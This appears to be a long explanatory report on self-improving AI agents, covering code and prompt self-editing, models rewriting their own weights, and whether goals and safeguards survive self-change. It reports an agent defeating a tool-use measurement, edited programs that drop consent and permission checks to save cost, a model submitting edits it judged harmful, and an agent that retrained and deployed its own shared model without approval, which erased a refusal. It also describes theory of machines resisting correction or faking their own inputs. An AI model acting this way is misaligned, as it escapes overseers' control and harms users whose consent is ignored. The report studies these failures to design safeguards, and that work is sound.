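In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent that edits the code sees only the proposal, so the logs could not show whether agents would do better if they saw the failure directly. Two controlled studies therefore tested this, mostly with small language models that revised their own written instructions for answering reasoning questions.

These edits almost never broke the agent. In the larger study, 472 of 480 edits by the model Qwen3-4B were usable, presumably because a badly written sentence does not stop a program from running. But the edits could still make the agent much less accurate. In the first study, the model started with sound instructions and saw one question it had got wrong, along with the correct answer. It then answered that question correctly with 14 of the 27 revised versions, about twice as many as expected by chance. But its score on all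 180 questions fell by 19 points on average. A typical revision corrected about 10 wrong answers and made about 44 correct answers wrong.

Much of the loss came from changes to one line, which told the model to keep its reasoning short and end with "Answer:". Revisions that changed this line lost 26 points on average, and those that kept it lost 5. When the line was changed, some answers ran past the length limit, and others were in a format that the scoring program did not recognise. Allowing longer answers and more formats reduced the average loss to about 10 points.

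In the second study, the model could not edit the line. Its edits broke only 5 to 7% of the correct answers, and sound instructions lost at most 1 point on held-out questions. The studies differed in other ways too, so the protected line may not be the only reason.

Edits helped most when many failures had the same cause and the model could change it. One researcher planted a rule in the model's instructions to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten. After up to eight rounds of edits, removing this rule raised the score on held-out questions by 13 to 15 points. When the instructions were sound, the same editing procedures brought no clear gain.

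The model also sometimes got the cause of a failure backwards. Another planted rule was to write counts as words, so it answered "five" where the scoring program required "5". In 6 of 12 cases, the model blamed the error on not following the rule, when following the rule had caused it. None of the 12 revisions solved the problem, and two stated the rule more firmly.

### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed diagnostic step had instructions specific to programming. In *Hyperagents* (March 2026), Zhang and colleagues tested whether hyperagents, which can rewrite this step, also improve at other kinds of work.

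In one task, the agent predicted whether a conference had accepted or rejected a research paper. In another, it wrote a reward function, a formula that scores a simulated robot's movements while the robot learns. The agents practised writing rewards for walking, and the final test was to write one that made the robot raise its body as high as possible. The table gives median scores on held-out tests after 100 rounds, with five runs of each version.

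| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted to these tasks by hand | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Hyperagents, with the initial agent making every edit | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.00 | 0.12 |

The zeros for paper decisions are misleading because the initial agent's answers were not in the required format, so part of the rise to 0.71 came from learning to use that format. The difference between the hyperagents and the hand-adapted system could be due to chance, but nobody had to adapt the hyperagents. On the 50 Polyglot tasks, the hyperagents went from 14% to 34%, which is similar to the original system.

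The researchers then moved hyperagents from these runs to a new task, grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems. They froze the part that makes changes, so it could improve the grader but not itself, and gave it 50 rounds. The initial version of this part typically produced graders that scored zero, while versions with experience of the other two tasks produced graders that scored 0.63. The graders scored 0.62 when the researchers moved only the part that makes changes, and 0.10 when they moved only the part that solves tasks.

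The hyperagents therefore carried over mainly a better way of making changes. Some had written code to record the scores of earlier versions, and kept notes on what had worked. One agent noted that a recent version accepted 94% of the papers and had become less accurate. It then wrote stricter criteria for rejecting papers. The agent noticed this regression by itself, though only because the system gave it the scores.

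Experience mostly helped hyperagents start faster. After 200 rounds with all of their code editable, experienced hyperagents reached 0.64 and new ones 0.61, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues kept the hyperagents from changing the tests or other fixed parts, such as the number of rounds and the time limit for each, partly to stop them from gaming their scores. They write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

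### Learning from more than one failure

A single failure often does not reveal what is wrong with an agent. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, give the agent more to compare. Their system, published in August 2026, makes three kinds of edit:

- The agent studies one failed task, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine.
- It compares its own attempts at two tasks, at least one of which it failed, to find a recurring weakness.
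- It compares its attempt with that of an agent from another branch of the family tree. If the other agent solved the task, it tries to adopt the approach that worked, but it writes the code itself.

A simplified version of the model shows why comparing failed tasks can help. Suppose an agent has 100 features, one of which is faulty, and each task depends on five. If one task fails, any of its five features could be at fault, so a random guess is right 20% of the time. If two tasks fail because of the same fault, they share the faulty feature and, on average, only about 0.16 of the others (4 × 4/99), so the agent can usually identify the fault. If the agent has several faults and the two tasks failed for different reasons, comparing them may not help or may point to the wrong feature.

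The system raised the score on a sample of Polyglot tasks from 50.8% to 93.2%, using an open language model, 24 edits and 200 test runs. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which favours agents whose descendants do well, reached 77.9% under the same limits. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the new agent solved 210 of 225 tasks. The score on the sample was 79.7% when the system did not compare two tasks, and 74.6% when it did not compare agents.

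The evidence from SWE-bench is weaker. The system's score rose from 68.3% to 78.3%, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 73.3%. The two systems' final scores differ by only three of the 60 tasks, too few to tell them apart. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of the experiments limited the number of independent runs they could report. The system also discards child agents that do not work. Better evidence does not guarantee that the language model will write a good edit.

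### Improvement without scores

Testing takes up much of the time in all these systems. If 80 children each attempt 60 tasks, that is 4,800 test runs. In November 2026, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, presented a system that does not test its agents on benchmark tasks while it improves them:

1. A language model reads the agent's code and proposes several improvements.
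2. The system makes each one in a separate copy of the agent.
3. Ordinary scripts check that each copy compiles, loads and still has the parts that an agent needs. They discard any copy that fails.
4. The language model reads the remaining copies, works out which changes are compatible, and writes those changes into a single new version.
5. Stricter checks also test the new version's tool calls and its main loop. If it fails, the system keeps the old version.

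On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, the agent's score rose from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin and Huxley machines reached 86.7% and 88.3%, each less than two tasks ahead, but took 8.8 and 3.2 times as long. Without the checks for working code, performance collapsed. In this experiment, the system had to check that the agent still worked but didn't need to measure how well.

This seems to conflict with the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs, where edits without selection produced almost no improvement. A stronger language model is probably part of the explanation. An agent that starts at 60% on a harder benchmark must be using a much stronger model than the 2024 one that edited the Darwin Gödel Machine's code, and a stronger model's edits may help on average. Combining several ideas in each version may also help.

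The risk is a change that makes the agent worse without stopping it from running. If a new version passes the checks but solves fewer tasks, every later version builds on it, and the system has no scores that would reveal the loss.

### Individuals, backups and archives

If an agent edited the only copy of its code and each edit had a 49% chance of leaving it working, it would still work after five edits about 3% of the time and after ten edits less than 0.1% of the time. At the 75% rate from Polyglot, those chances would be 24% and 6%. Stronger models probably break their own code less often, but even with a 99% chance per edit, an agent would have only a 37% chance of still working after 100 edits.

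None of these systems takes that risk, because the agent edits a copy of itself and a program it cannot change checks whether the copy works. A bad edit wastes only one attempt. A single backup is enough for this protection. The version of the Darwin Gödel Machine without an archive worked this way and always had a working agent, but its best score rose by only three points in 80 rounds. A modified copy that still ran replaced its parent even if it solved fewer tasks, and the system could not go back.

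An archive lets the system return to earlier versions and build new agents from weaker ones. In the family tree of the best SWE-bench agent, the score fell twice from parent to child before it rose again. A rule that kept only immediate improvements would have deleted those ancestors. The idea of going back is older than language models. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Schmidhuber's work in the 1990s on algorithms that undo earlier self-modifications.

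The population therefore survives even though many of its members do not. This is easy to arrange for programming agents, because copying them takes few resources and a copy can fail on a practice task without harming anyone. It is harder for a machine whose mistakes have physical effects. A planetary rover can store many versions of its software, but if one version drives it off a cliff during a test, the others are lost too.

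## Can a neural network rewrite its own weights?

The agents in these experiments rewrote their code or their instructions, but the weights of their language models stayed the same. Weights are much harder to edit. A programmer who wants to change how an agent opens files can look for the function that opens files. A language model has billions of weights, and none of them has a name or a comment. Yang, Salzmann and Süsstrunk (2025), in *Weight Space Representation Learning with Neural Fields*, note that people have traditionally seen weights as opaque by-products of training. Many answers also depend on the same weights, so a change that corrects one answer can spoil others.

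### Catastrophic forgetting

Even in a network with two weights, correcting one answer can make another wrong. Suppose the weights are 2 and 3. The network answers question A by adding them, which gives 5. It answers question B with the first weight alone and question C with the second. All three answers are right until the correct answer to B changes from 2 to 4. Training on B alone raises the first weight to 4, which changes the network's answer to A to 7, although the correct answer is still 5.

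Catastrophic forgetting happens when training a neural network on something new damages what it could already do. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, taught a very small language model to add three-digit numbers, then reverse digits, then sort them, and finally add modulo 1000. As it learned each new task, it completely lost the ability to do the earlier ones.

The usual remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. Training the two-weight network on A and B together produces weights of 4 and 1, which give the correct answer for both. A language model can generate the old examples itself. Before each new task, Marek and colleagues froze a copy of their model and had it generate examples of the earlier tasks, and the forgetting disappeared.

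Replay cannot increase a network's capacity. With the weights 4 and 1, the network now answers 1 to C instead of 3. No pair of weights gets all three questions right, because the network's answer to A is always the sum of its other two answers. Marek and colleagues saw the same conflict in a small model that had little spare capacity because it had trained on so much text. It could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English.

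Somebody also has to decide what the model rehearses. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, trained a model on medical questions while it rehearsed four older kinds of task. It kept 96% of its correct answers on four other kinds that it had not rehearsed. In another test, without rehearsal, a model lost 3.56% of answers and gained 3.61%, so its average score barely changed despite the losses.

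The size of the training steps also affects how much a network learns and forgets. In one of Cho and colleagues' comparisons, small steps raised the score on the new task by 12 points and preserved 97% of earlier correct answers. Steps a hundred times larger lowered the new-task score and preserved 33%. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces much of the forgetting to the weights that produce words the new data rarely contains. Changing one training setting for those weights reduced the forgetting by 39 to 68%, but repairing them after training recovered less than 5% of what was lost.

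### Models that write their own training data

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, presented SEAL, a method in which a model helps retrain itself. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", in this case a list of statements that follow from the passage. An ordinary training procedure then adjusts the weights to fit those statements. This procedure is fixed, as *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out, so the model chooses what to study but not how each weight changes.

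The model also learns to write better self-edits. It writes several for each passage, and the system trains a separate copy of the model on each one. The copies then answer questions about the passage without seeing it, and the system trains the model to write more self-edits like the one that worked best. Before this training, the model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage itself raised this only to 33.5%, while training on SEAL's self-edits raised it to 47.0%, about the same as training on statements written by the much larger GPT-4.1.

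On a set of visual puzzles, the model chose how to vary the examples and which training settings to use. Practice raised the share of self-edits that led to a correct answer from 20% to 72.5%. But there were only eight test puzzles, and the researchers had picked puzzles that a good choice of settings could solve.

SEAL did nothing to prevent forgetting. When Zweiger and colleagues applied one self-edit after another, the model gradually got worse at questions about earlier passages. *STABLE* (2025) adds a gate that tests each self-edit for forgetting before accepting it. Another option is to keep new facts outside the weights. In *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write*, Kim made 10,000 updates in a row. With ordinary training, the model recalled at most 36.3% of them and lost its ability to predict normal text. With a separate store of facts, it recalled 99.9%,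 and 98.2% of unrelated answers stayed the same.

### An agent inside the training run

The company doubleAI gave an agent control over more of the process. Its *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes how the agent watches a network train, looks for what the network fails to learn, and changes the data, the training goal, the rule for updating weights or the network's structure. The agent can also write small programs and insert them as "code layers".

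In one experiment, a network learned standard algorithms but failed on problem sizes that fell between those in its training data, as if it could sort 8 or 12 numbers but not 10. Training for twice as long did not help, but adding code layers during training raised its accuracy at the missing sizes from 33% to 79%. A program is well suited to filling this kind of gap because it applies the same rule at every size, as the adding circuit does in every column.

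In that experiment the agent worked on another network, but doubleAI then had the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash act as the agent on itself. The model's accuracy on two mathematics competitions rose from 64% to 71% with an added code layer that reads its internal numbers. A person can read and remove this layer because it is code, which avoids part of the difficulty with weights.

### Changing weights by reasoning

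A model can also change existing weights directly, without any training. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make a much smaller model better at mathematics. The small model often repeated itself until it reached its answer-length limit. Astra traced this to two layers and changed 0.016% of the weights, and the model's score on a mathematics benchmark rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

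*Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) emphasises that the edit removed an obstacle and added no mathematical ability. Astra could hardly improve another small model that rarely repeated itself. *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) argues that a skilled researcher could have made such edits, and *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) reports the same effect from two standard calculations that took about a minute each. These are good replies to the claim that Astra's skill is superhuman. But a machine that repairs itself doesn't need to do so better than people, as long as it can do so when they are not there.

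Astra was far more capable than the model it edited. Later in November 2026, Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, tested whether a model could do this to itself. They used Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, and gave it sessions with these steps:

1. The model receives its own graded answers to 256 practice problems in mathematics.
2. It writes code that reads its weights and saves changed versions of them.
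3. It may run the weights up to 20 times, with many problems in each run. It can inspect the numbers inside the layers, or compare the edited and unedited versions on the same problems with the same random seeds, which set the random choices in an answer.
4. It submits an edit or withdraws it.

The software blocked every form of training, so the model had to choose each change by reasoning about it.

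The model noticed that nearly all the answers it finished were correct, but that many ran out of space. In one session it compared 20 finished answers with 20 unfinished ones and found a direction *u* in which the numbers inside the eighth layer differed. It then weakened what that layer wrote in this direction by 5%. If *W* is one of the layer's output matrices, which are tables of weights, the new matrix is

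*W′* = *W* − 0.05 · *uu*ᵀ*W*

If the layer's original output were (3, 4) and *u* pointed along the first coordinate, the new output would be (2.85, 4). The edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 58.3%.

For the next sessions, Fan and colleagues added a check. Before the model could submit an edit, the software tested it on 256 practice problems that the model could not read or use. The model then decided whether to submit the edit. The table covers the first eight of these sessions.

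| Session | Edit | Change in the reserved check (points) | Decision | Change on 490 unseen problems (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Faster fading of earlier text in 7 layers | +2.5 | Submitted | +0.5 |
| 2 | Reversal of one direction in layer 63 | +6.6 | Submitted | +4.0 |
| 5 | Changed rate of fading in one layer | +0.2 | Withdrawn | Not tested |
| 6 | Changed rate of fading in 9 layers | +0.2 | Withdrawn | Not tested |
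| 8 | Slightly faster fading in 48 layers | +2.5 | Submitted | +6.6 |
| 3, 4 and 7 | None kept | None | Withdrawn | Not tested |

The model therefore withdrew in five of the eight sessions. The gain in session 1 could be due to chance, but the gains in sessions 2 and 8 are too large for that.

As with Astra's edit, most of the improvement probably came from finishing more answers. The share that hit the length limit fell from 33.6% to 26.1% after the edit from session 8. Only 5.6% of the original model's answers were stuck in a loop, so a higher limit might have let many of the other cut-off answers finish, though the longer answers would have taken more compute.

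### Why the smaller models broke themselves

Before introducing the reserved check, Fan and colleagues gave the same task to three smaller models from the same family. The model with 2 billion weights made no edit. About 90% of its code failed, and its output described it as "a text model without actual neural network weights".

The 4-billion-parameter model guessed at its edits. It compared its edited and unedited versions 17 times. Each time, the unedited version solved 40 to 50% of the problems and the edited version solved none. The model kept adding edits anyway and removed them only at the end.

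The 9-billion-parameter model mostly added random noise to its last layers. It tested the changes only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not show that it was now failing problems it had previously solved. It submitted the changes even though it had concluded that they made things worse or had no effect. Its accuracy on unseen problems fell from 47.5% to 0%, and every answer was garbled text.

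Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability appears only in larger models. The exact size at which it appears is uncertain because each smaller model had just one complete session of this kind. The largest model differed mainly in how it used evidence. It measured before editing and usually dropped changes that its tests did not support.

### Repairing a damaged copy

In another experiment, Fan and colleagues copied the 27-billion-parameter model and replaced eight rows of one matrix in the copy with very large random numbers. The copy could no longer solve any problem. The undamaged model did the repair, with no information about the damage except that some values in the copy were wrong. Its tools let it run and read the copy but gave it no access to the original weights.

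The model first edited the early layers, but those edits failed. It then compared the largest weight in each matrix with the typical one. The largest weight was 1,397 times the typical size in the damaged matrix and at most 162 times in the others. The model limited every weight in that matrix, and in 19 others, to 15 times the typical size.

The copy's accuracy on unseen text problems rose from 0% to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original model. Limiting only the damaged matrix would have given 55.0%, so the other 19 changes lowered accuracy. On six sets of image problems that were not used in the repair, the copy recovered 83% of the original accuracy.

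The repair shrank the wrong values enough to stop them disrupting everything else, but it did not recover the original ones. Shrinking them was enough because the original values mattered little. With weaker noise in the same eight rows, the model had scored about as well as before. A fault that leaves the weights at normal sizes would not stand out by size. If a clean copy exists, restoring it is simpler and brings back all the accuracy.

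The experiment also does not show that a broken model can repair itself. The damaged copy could not finish a mathematics problem, let alone search its own weights for a fault. A machine that relied on this method would need a second, working copy of the model.

### A copy, a paired test and the option to withdraw

The same separation protected the models that edited themselves. The weights used for reasoning stayed fixed during a session, and each edit affected only the version under test, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine. The 4-billion-parameter model could therefore still withdraw its edits after 17 failed tests.

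A paired test helps only if it includes problems that the old version gets right, which is where the 9-billion-parameter model went wrong. A set of 256 problems is also small. Sessions 1 and 8 had identical results in the reserved check, but one edit did almost nothing and the other was the best.

The usefulness of the option to withdraw depends on the model's judgement. The 27-billion model used it well, but the 9-billion model submitted an edit that its own assessment did not support. A fixed rule rejecting any edit that lowered the score on reserved problems would have blocked that edit.

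Fan and colleagues report that the accuracy of the model in use rose and never fell over the eight sessions, because each submitted edit replaced the one before. This was partly luck, since every session started from the original weights and the check compared each edit with the original model instead of the version it would replace. If session 8 had come before session 2, the replacement would have lowered accuracy from 63.8% to 61.3%.

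The tests of these self-edits also covered only mathematics. An edit to 48 layers can affect everything the model writes, including how it responds to dangerous requests, and a mathematics score would not measure those effects. Fan and colleagues recommend evaluating every new version for safety as well as for the task, and having a person approve it before use.

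## Do a machine's goals and safeguards survive its own changes?

A change can raise a machine's score while erasing its purpose or limits. This is the fifth grade of failure. According to an old argument, a rational machine would prevent this without outside help, because it would have a reason to protect its goals. The argument is sound under certain conditions, but today's AI agents don't meet them.

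### Why a rational machine would protect its goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in a March 2008 talk, transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), that a machine that chooses actions by their expected results will judge a change to its goal in the same way. It can judge the change only by the goal it has now. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books and an arsonist who suggests that it should burn them. If the agent adopted the new goal, it would later destroy what it now values, so it has a strong reason to refuse.

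It would also refuse changes that its owners want. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), a chess robot resists an attempt to make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

Omohundro allowed for some exceptions, which he considered rare. To save memory, a machine might delete a part of its goal that it never expects to use. It might adopt a goal of taking revenge even when revenge would leave it worse off, and reveal that goal to deter attackers. A machine that has run out of money might let a marketer pay it to care about selling the marketer's products.

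### Three ways to judge a rewrite

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned the argument into a theorem and found that whether it holds depends on how the machine calculates the value of a change. In their model, every action combines a move in the world with a choice of program or goal for the next step. In one example, a machine plays chess through a text interface, and a bug lets it type a command that replaces its goal with a function that always returns 1, the highest possible score.

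Suppose the machine has 100 games left and predicts it will win 60 of them. With the new goal it would have no reason to win, so it might win only five, by luck. Whether it types the command depends on how it predicts and scores those games.

| Type of machine | How it judges the command | Value if it types the command | Value if it does not | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the goal it would have afterwards | 100 | 60 | Types it |
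| Ignorant | By its present goal, assuming that it would play as before | 60 | 60 | May do either |
| Realistic | By its present goal, allowing for how it would then play | 5 | 60 | Does not type it |

The realistic machine gives an action *a* the value

*Q*(*a*) = E[*u* + *γ* · *V*(next program)]

Here *u* is the utility of the next step, *γ* is a number below 1 that gives later utility less weight, and *V* is the value of everything the next program will do. The machine calculates both *u* and *V* with its current utility function.

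Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic machine starts with the best possible program, every program it later adopts will also make the best choices by the original goal. Suppose the current program makes the best choices, and a candidate replacement would choose worse after some observation. Every observation has a nonzero probability in the model, so adopting the candidate would give lower expected utility than keeping the current program, and the machine never adopts it. The same reasoning applies at each later step. The machine may still rewrite itself in harmless ways, for example to run faster.

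They acknowledge that realistic machines serve their original goal well almost by definition. The more useful result is that the other two types can fail badly. The ignorant machine is the more ordinary danger. It calculates as if its future behaviour were fixed, so it might damage its own circuits.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem assumes that the machine can predict what each change will do to it. Nobody can predict this for changes to the weights of a large neural network, and the 9-billion-parameter model that reduced itself to garbled text couldn't either.

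It also covers changes to the machine's program or goal, but not to its inputs. Omohundro had warned that a chess robot whose goal is to maximize its counter of games won could increase the counter without winning any games. His remedy was to define the goal in terms of what should happen in the world. This is hard because a machine learns about the world only through its inputs.

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study machines that can replace those inputs using an imaginary device called a delusion box. Let *p* be the machine's estimate of the probability that it has such a box, and *r* the average reward it expects if it doesn't use the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box earns at least *p* on average, because the machine can set its reward to 1. Not using it earns at most *p* · *r* + (1 − *p*). A reward-seeking machine will therefore use the box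 once *p* is greater than 1/(2 − *r*). If *r* is 0.5, the machine will use the box once it estimates a probability above two-thirds that it has one.

Machines that seek an observable goal or try to make correct predictions also end up using the box. Of the four types that Ring and Orseau compare, only the knowledge-seeking machine avoids constant use, because it learns nothing from inputs it has written itself. They add that a Gödel machine's proofs would not prevent the problem.

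Ring and Orseau also consider an environment that can alter the machine's code. In a simplified case, they show that the reward-seeking machine's best behaviour is the same as that of a machine whose only aim is to keep its code unchanged. Its code and goal would then survive, but it would do none of the work that people built it for.

A machine can also give up its abilities for the sake of its goal. *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) introduced the Simpleton Gambit, an offer of a higher reward than the machine could get in any other way if it makes itself unable to do anything except a default action (LessWrong, *Simpleton Gambit*). A machine that maximises utility accepts the offer, much as the Gödel machine may delete its proof searcher to press a lever faster. If the machine misjudged the offer, it can no longer correct the mistake.

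Even where the theorem applies, a goal that survives can be a problem. Everitt and colleagues expect a realistic machine to resist if its designers try to correct a badly specified original goal. The machine may also remove its own tendency to explore, since exploring usually means giving up some utility.

### A score that rewards the loss of a safeguard

Agents built on language models do not choose their edits by calculating expected utility. Their limits depend on weights, instructions and ordinary code, and they often have no explicit goal for a theorem to refer to. In recent experiments, they have lost safeguards because losing them raised a score, because no test measured them, or because an instruction specified a result but no limits. Several of these causes can apply at once.

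Zhang and colleagues ran into the problem of a flawed score when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine on a different task. Language models sometimes falsely report using a tool, and the researchers scored agents on whether they avoided this. One version scored highly by defeating the measurement without solving the problem. This is a single case, but it could happen again, because a system that keeps whatever scores well will keep a false solution as readily as a real one if both get the same score.

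*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, from October 2026, shows more clearly how a safeguard disappears. In its experiments, language models repeatedly edited small programs that check permission before opening protected records, writing files, using tools or acting on a user's consent. Each series of edits began with a correct program. The language models stayed the same, and in the main study so did the rules about what the programs could do. The models were told to make each program more efficient without breaking any of its rules. The researchers recorded each program's actions separately, so a program could not pass by refusing everything.

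In the consent task, asking the user counted as 12 units and carrying out the action as 1, and lower totals were better. One program received four requests to publish something, and the user withdrew consent after the second. The program asked once and reused the answer, so it published all four times, for a total of 12 + 4 = 16 units. A repaired version asked each time and published only twice, for a total of 48 + 2 = 50. A system that selects only for the lowest total will choose the faulty version.

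In each of 12 rounds, a language model (Devstral 2, GLM 4.7 Flash or Qwen3 Coder) wrote two new versions. Versions had to pass only half of the kinds of test in the first three rounds, and all of them from the fourth round on.

| Instruction and starting point for edits | Unsafe consent programs at the end (of 72) | Fully correct programs, all tasks (of 288) | Average saving, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
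| Cheaper, editing the latest version | 48 | 193 | 60.9% |
| Cheaper, editing the original program | 7 | 269 | 47.9% |
| Clearer code, editing the latest version | 30 | 244 | 33.1% |
| Cheaper, with all the tests from the start | 0 | 288 | 43.4% |

When the models edited the latest consent program to make it cheaper, 60 of the 61 edits that made a safe program unsafe also reduced its cost. The highest saving in the table is misleading because part of it came from skipping checks the rules required.

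But cost was not the only cause. In a follow-up, the researchers asked Qwen3 Coder for clearer code and ignored cost when choosing between versions, and all six consent programs still ended up unsafe. When cost did decide between versions in the same task, GPT-5.6 Sol saved 75.8%, and none of its programs that went into use were unsafe. A better editor can evidently find savings without breaking the rules.

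When all the tests were used from the start, every final program was correct and still used much less computation than the original. The 43.4% does not include the computation used for testing. If each version handled the standard workload only once, testing used more computation than the edits saved, but if each handled it 100 times, the total, including tests, was about 37% lower than with the original program.

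### A safeguard that no test covers

Passing every test was not enough when the rules changed later. In another experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 edited programs in 48 runs. To choose between versions, the system used either OpenEvolve, a search program, or parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine's own code. After eight rounds, the researchers added a new kind of permission rule and tests for it.

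One program saved the answer to each permission check with a version number, and checked again only if the number changed. This was safe until the service let people pass their permission on to others. After that, if someone further up the chain lost permission, the version number stayed the same and the program kept acting on the saved answer.

The new tests gave this program a score of zero, but the system still ranked it by its old score. The system kept choosing the faulty program up to round 100, even though the archive contained correct programs from rounds 9 and 13. The same thing happened in 22 of the 48 histories, and each of those archives contained a correct alternative. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive protected it from bad edits, but here the stored scores kept a bad program in use.

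Recalculating the stored scores solved most of the problem. After 60 rounds, all 48 chosen programs passed the updated tests, but three were unsafe on new combinations of events, compared with 25 when the system kept the old scores. Retesting old programs only before editing them, and not before running them, did not change how many unsafe programs ran.

The original programs remained correct after the change because they checked the current permission before every action, so nobody had to foresee the new rule. Checking every time is a general rule, like the adding circuit's, and it looked wasteful while the tests covered only the old conditions. In a related experiment, 22 of 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol became unsafe when the rules changed, while all the originals stayed correct. Qwen3 Coder's programs also stayed correct, so here the more capable editor produced the more fragile programs.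 This was not a general pattern, since in a third task the unsafe programs came from Sonnet.

### How the programs recovered

Detecting an unsafe program did not always stop it. If the current program and both new versions failed the tests, the default was to keep the current one. In a follow-up with 198 histories, the tests rejected every unsafe program from the fourth round on, but unsafe code still ran in 346 rounds because no replacement had passed. All but one of these cases came from Qwen3 Coder. Going back to the original program would have avoided them, since the rules had not changed.

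Recovery also depended on whether the language model edited the faulty program or the original. The researchers gave the models that wrote 42 unsafe programs six rounds to fix them. Fourteen programs were still unsafe when the models edited the faulty version, but only one was when they edited the original with the same information about the failure. Starting from a faulty program probably leads a weaker model to keep the shortcut that caused the fault. The choice hardly mattered for stronger models, as GPT-5.6 Sol repaired all 42 either way and Sonnet repaired 41 or 42.

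A program that ends up correct may have been unsafe earlier. In the follow-up, all 66 of Sonnet's histories ended with a correct program, but in 39 of them an unsafe one had run earlier. If an unsafe program publishes documents or opens customer files, repairing it later doesn't undo the harm.

These were small programs with clear rules and a correct version to start from. The language model that edited them stayed the same, so the experiments do not test what happens when a machine changes how it makes changes.

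### An instruction that names a result but no limits

A safeguard can also disappear because an agent interprets its task more broadly than anyone intended. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) describes an experiment in which the same language model ran both a coding agent and the application that the agent had to maintain. The application translated plain English into an invented query language called kelp, and at first it got every test question wrong.

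The researchers told the agent that users were getting incorrect answers and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly, without mentioning training. The agent identified the shared model as the cause, trained it further and deployed the new version. The new model then ran both the application and all later copies of the agent, so the agent had reprogrammed itself while making an ordinary repair.

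Agents were more likely to propose retraining when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when the application offered a clear way to fix the problem. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or code suggested it, though they were less reliable at completing the whole update.

The agent had access to the training tools and the means of replacing the model, so it did not need to break into anything. Retraining is a normal way to improve a model's answers. A human engineer might have had the same idea, but would probably have asked before replacing a model that other services relied on. The instruction described the result users needed but did not specify what the agent could change to achieve it.

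The retraining also had effects unrelated to kelp. In one test, the model no longer refused something it had earlier learned to refuse. In another, it absorbed sensitive information and could later reproduce it without access to the source. Both changes affected every service and agent that used the model. A test of kelp translations would have detected neither change, so the failure to measure a safeguard made the results of a vague instruction worse.

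Stricter wording would improve the instruction, but somebody would still have to test the refusals. Irregular recommends deciding separately whether an agent may change the model and whether the changed model may go into service. Permission to train and permission to deploy can each be reasonable, but an agent with both can make a lasting change that nobody approved.

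## Which parts should stay fixed, and how is a bad change undone?

A machine that can change everything about itself can also change whatever protects it from bad changes. Designers can prevent this by keeping some parts out of its reach, usually the tests, the permissions, a copy of the last working version and the program that switches between versions. These parts form a fixed core, which only people may edit.

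### One change from proposal to release

Take the program that reads invoices and has started to receive French dates. Suppose it handles 10,000 invoices a day and an agent maintains its code. A change could go through these steps:

1. The agent sees that the program has set aside dozens of invoices, and it proposes a routine for French dates. The core checks that the agent has permission to edit the date routines.
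2. The agent writes the routine in an isolated copy of the program, which cannot make payments or reach the network.
3. The core tests the copy on French and ordinary invoices that the agent has never seen.
4. The copy reads live invoices alongside the old version. The core compares the results but uses only those of the old version.
5. The core gives the new version 1% of the invoices, then 10%, then all of them.
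6. A watchdog timer counts down from ten seconds, and the new version has to keep resetting it. If the timer reaches zero, the core restarts the old version.
7. The core also returns to the old version if too many results look wrong, for example if payments fall due before the date of the invoice. It keeps the old version for a month after the full release.

Zhang and colleagues took precautions like those in step 2 by running their hyperagents' code in containers with limited time and memory and no general network access. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a procedure like step 4 for industrial machines, in which the new part takes over only when its output has settled. If several parts have to change together and one switch fails, the system goes back to all the old parts.

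A watchdog timer detects a program that has crashed or frozen, but not one that keeps running and gives wrong answers. Staged release can reveal some wrong answers, provided that something checks for them. Suppose the new routine misreads one invoice in 1,000. If it receives 1% of the invoices for a day, it handles 100, and there is a 90% chance that it makes no mistake. If it receives 10% for a week, it handles 7,000 and makes about seven mistakes, compared with 70 in a week of full use.

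### Simplex

Sha and colleagues wanted to make upgrades less frightening. They describe a factory that never adopted a better process, although it had worked in a pilot plant. The technician who wrote the control programs had left, and the last attempt to modify them had stopped production.

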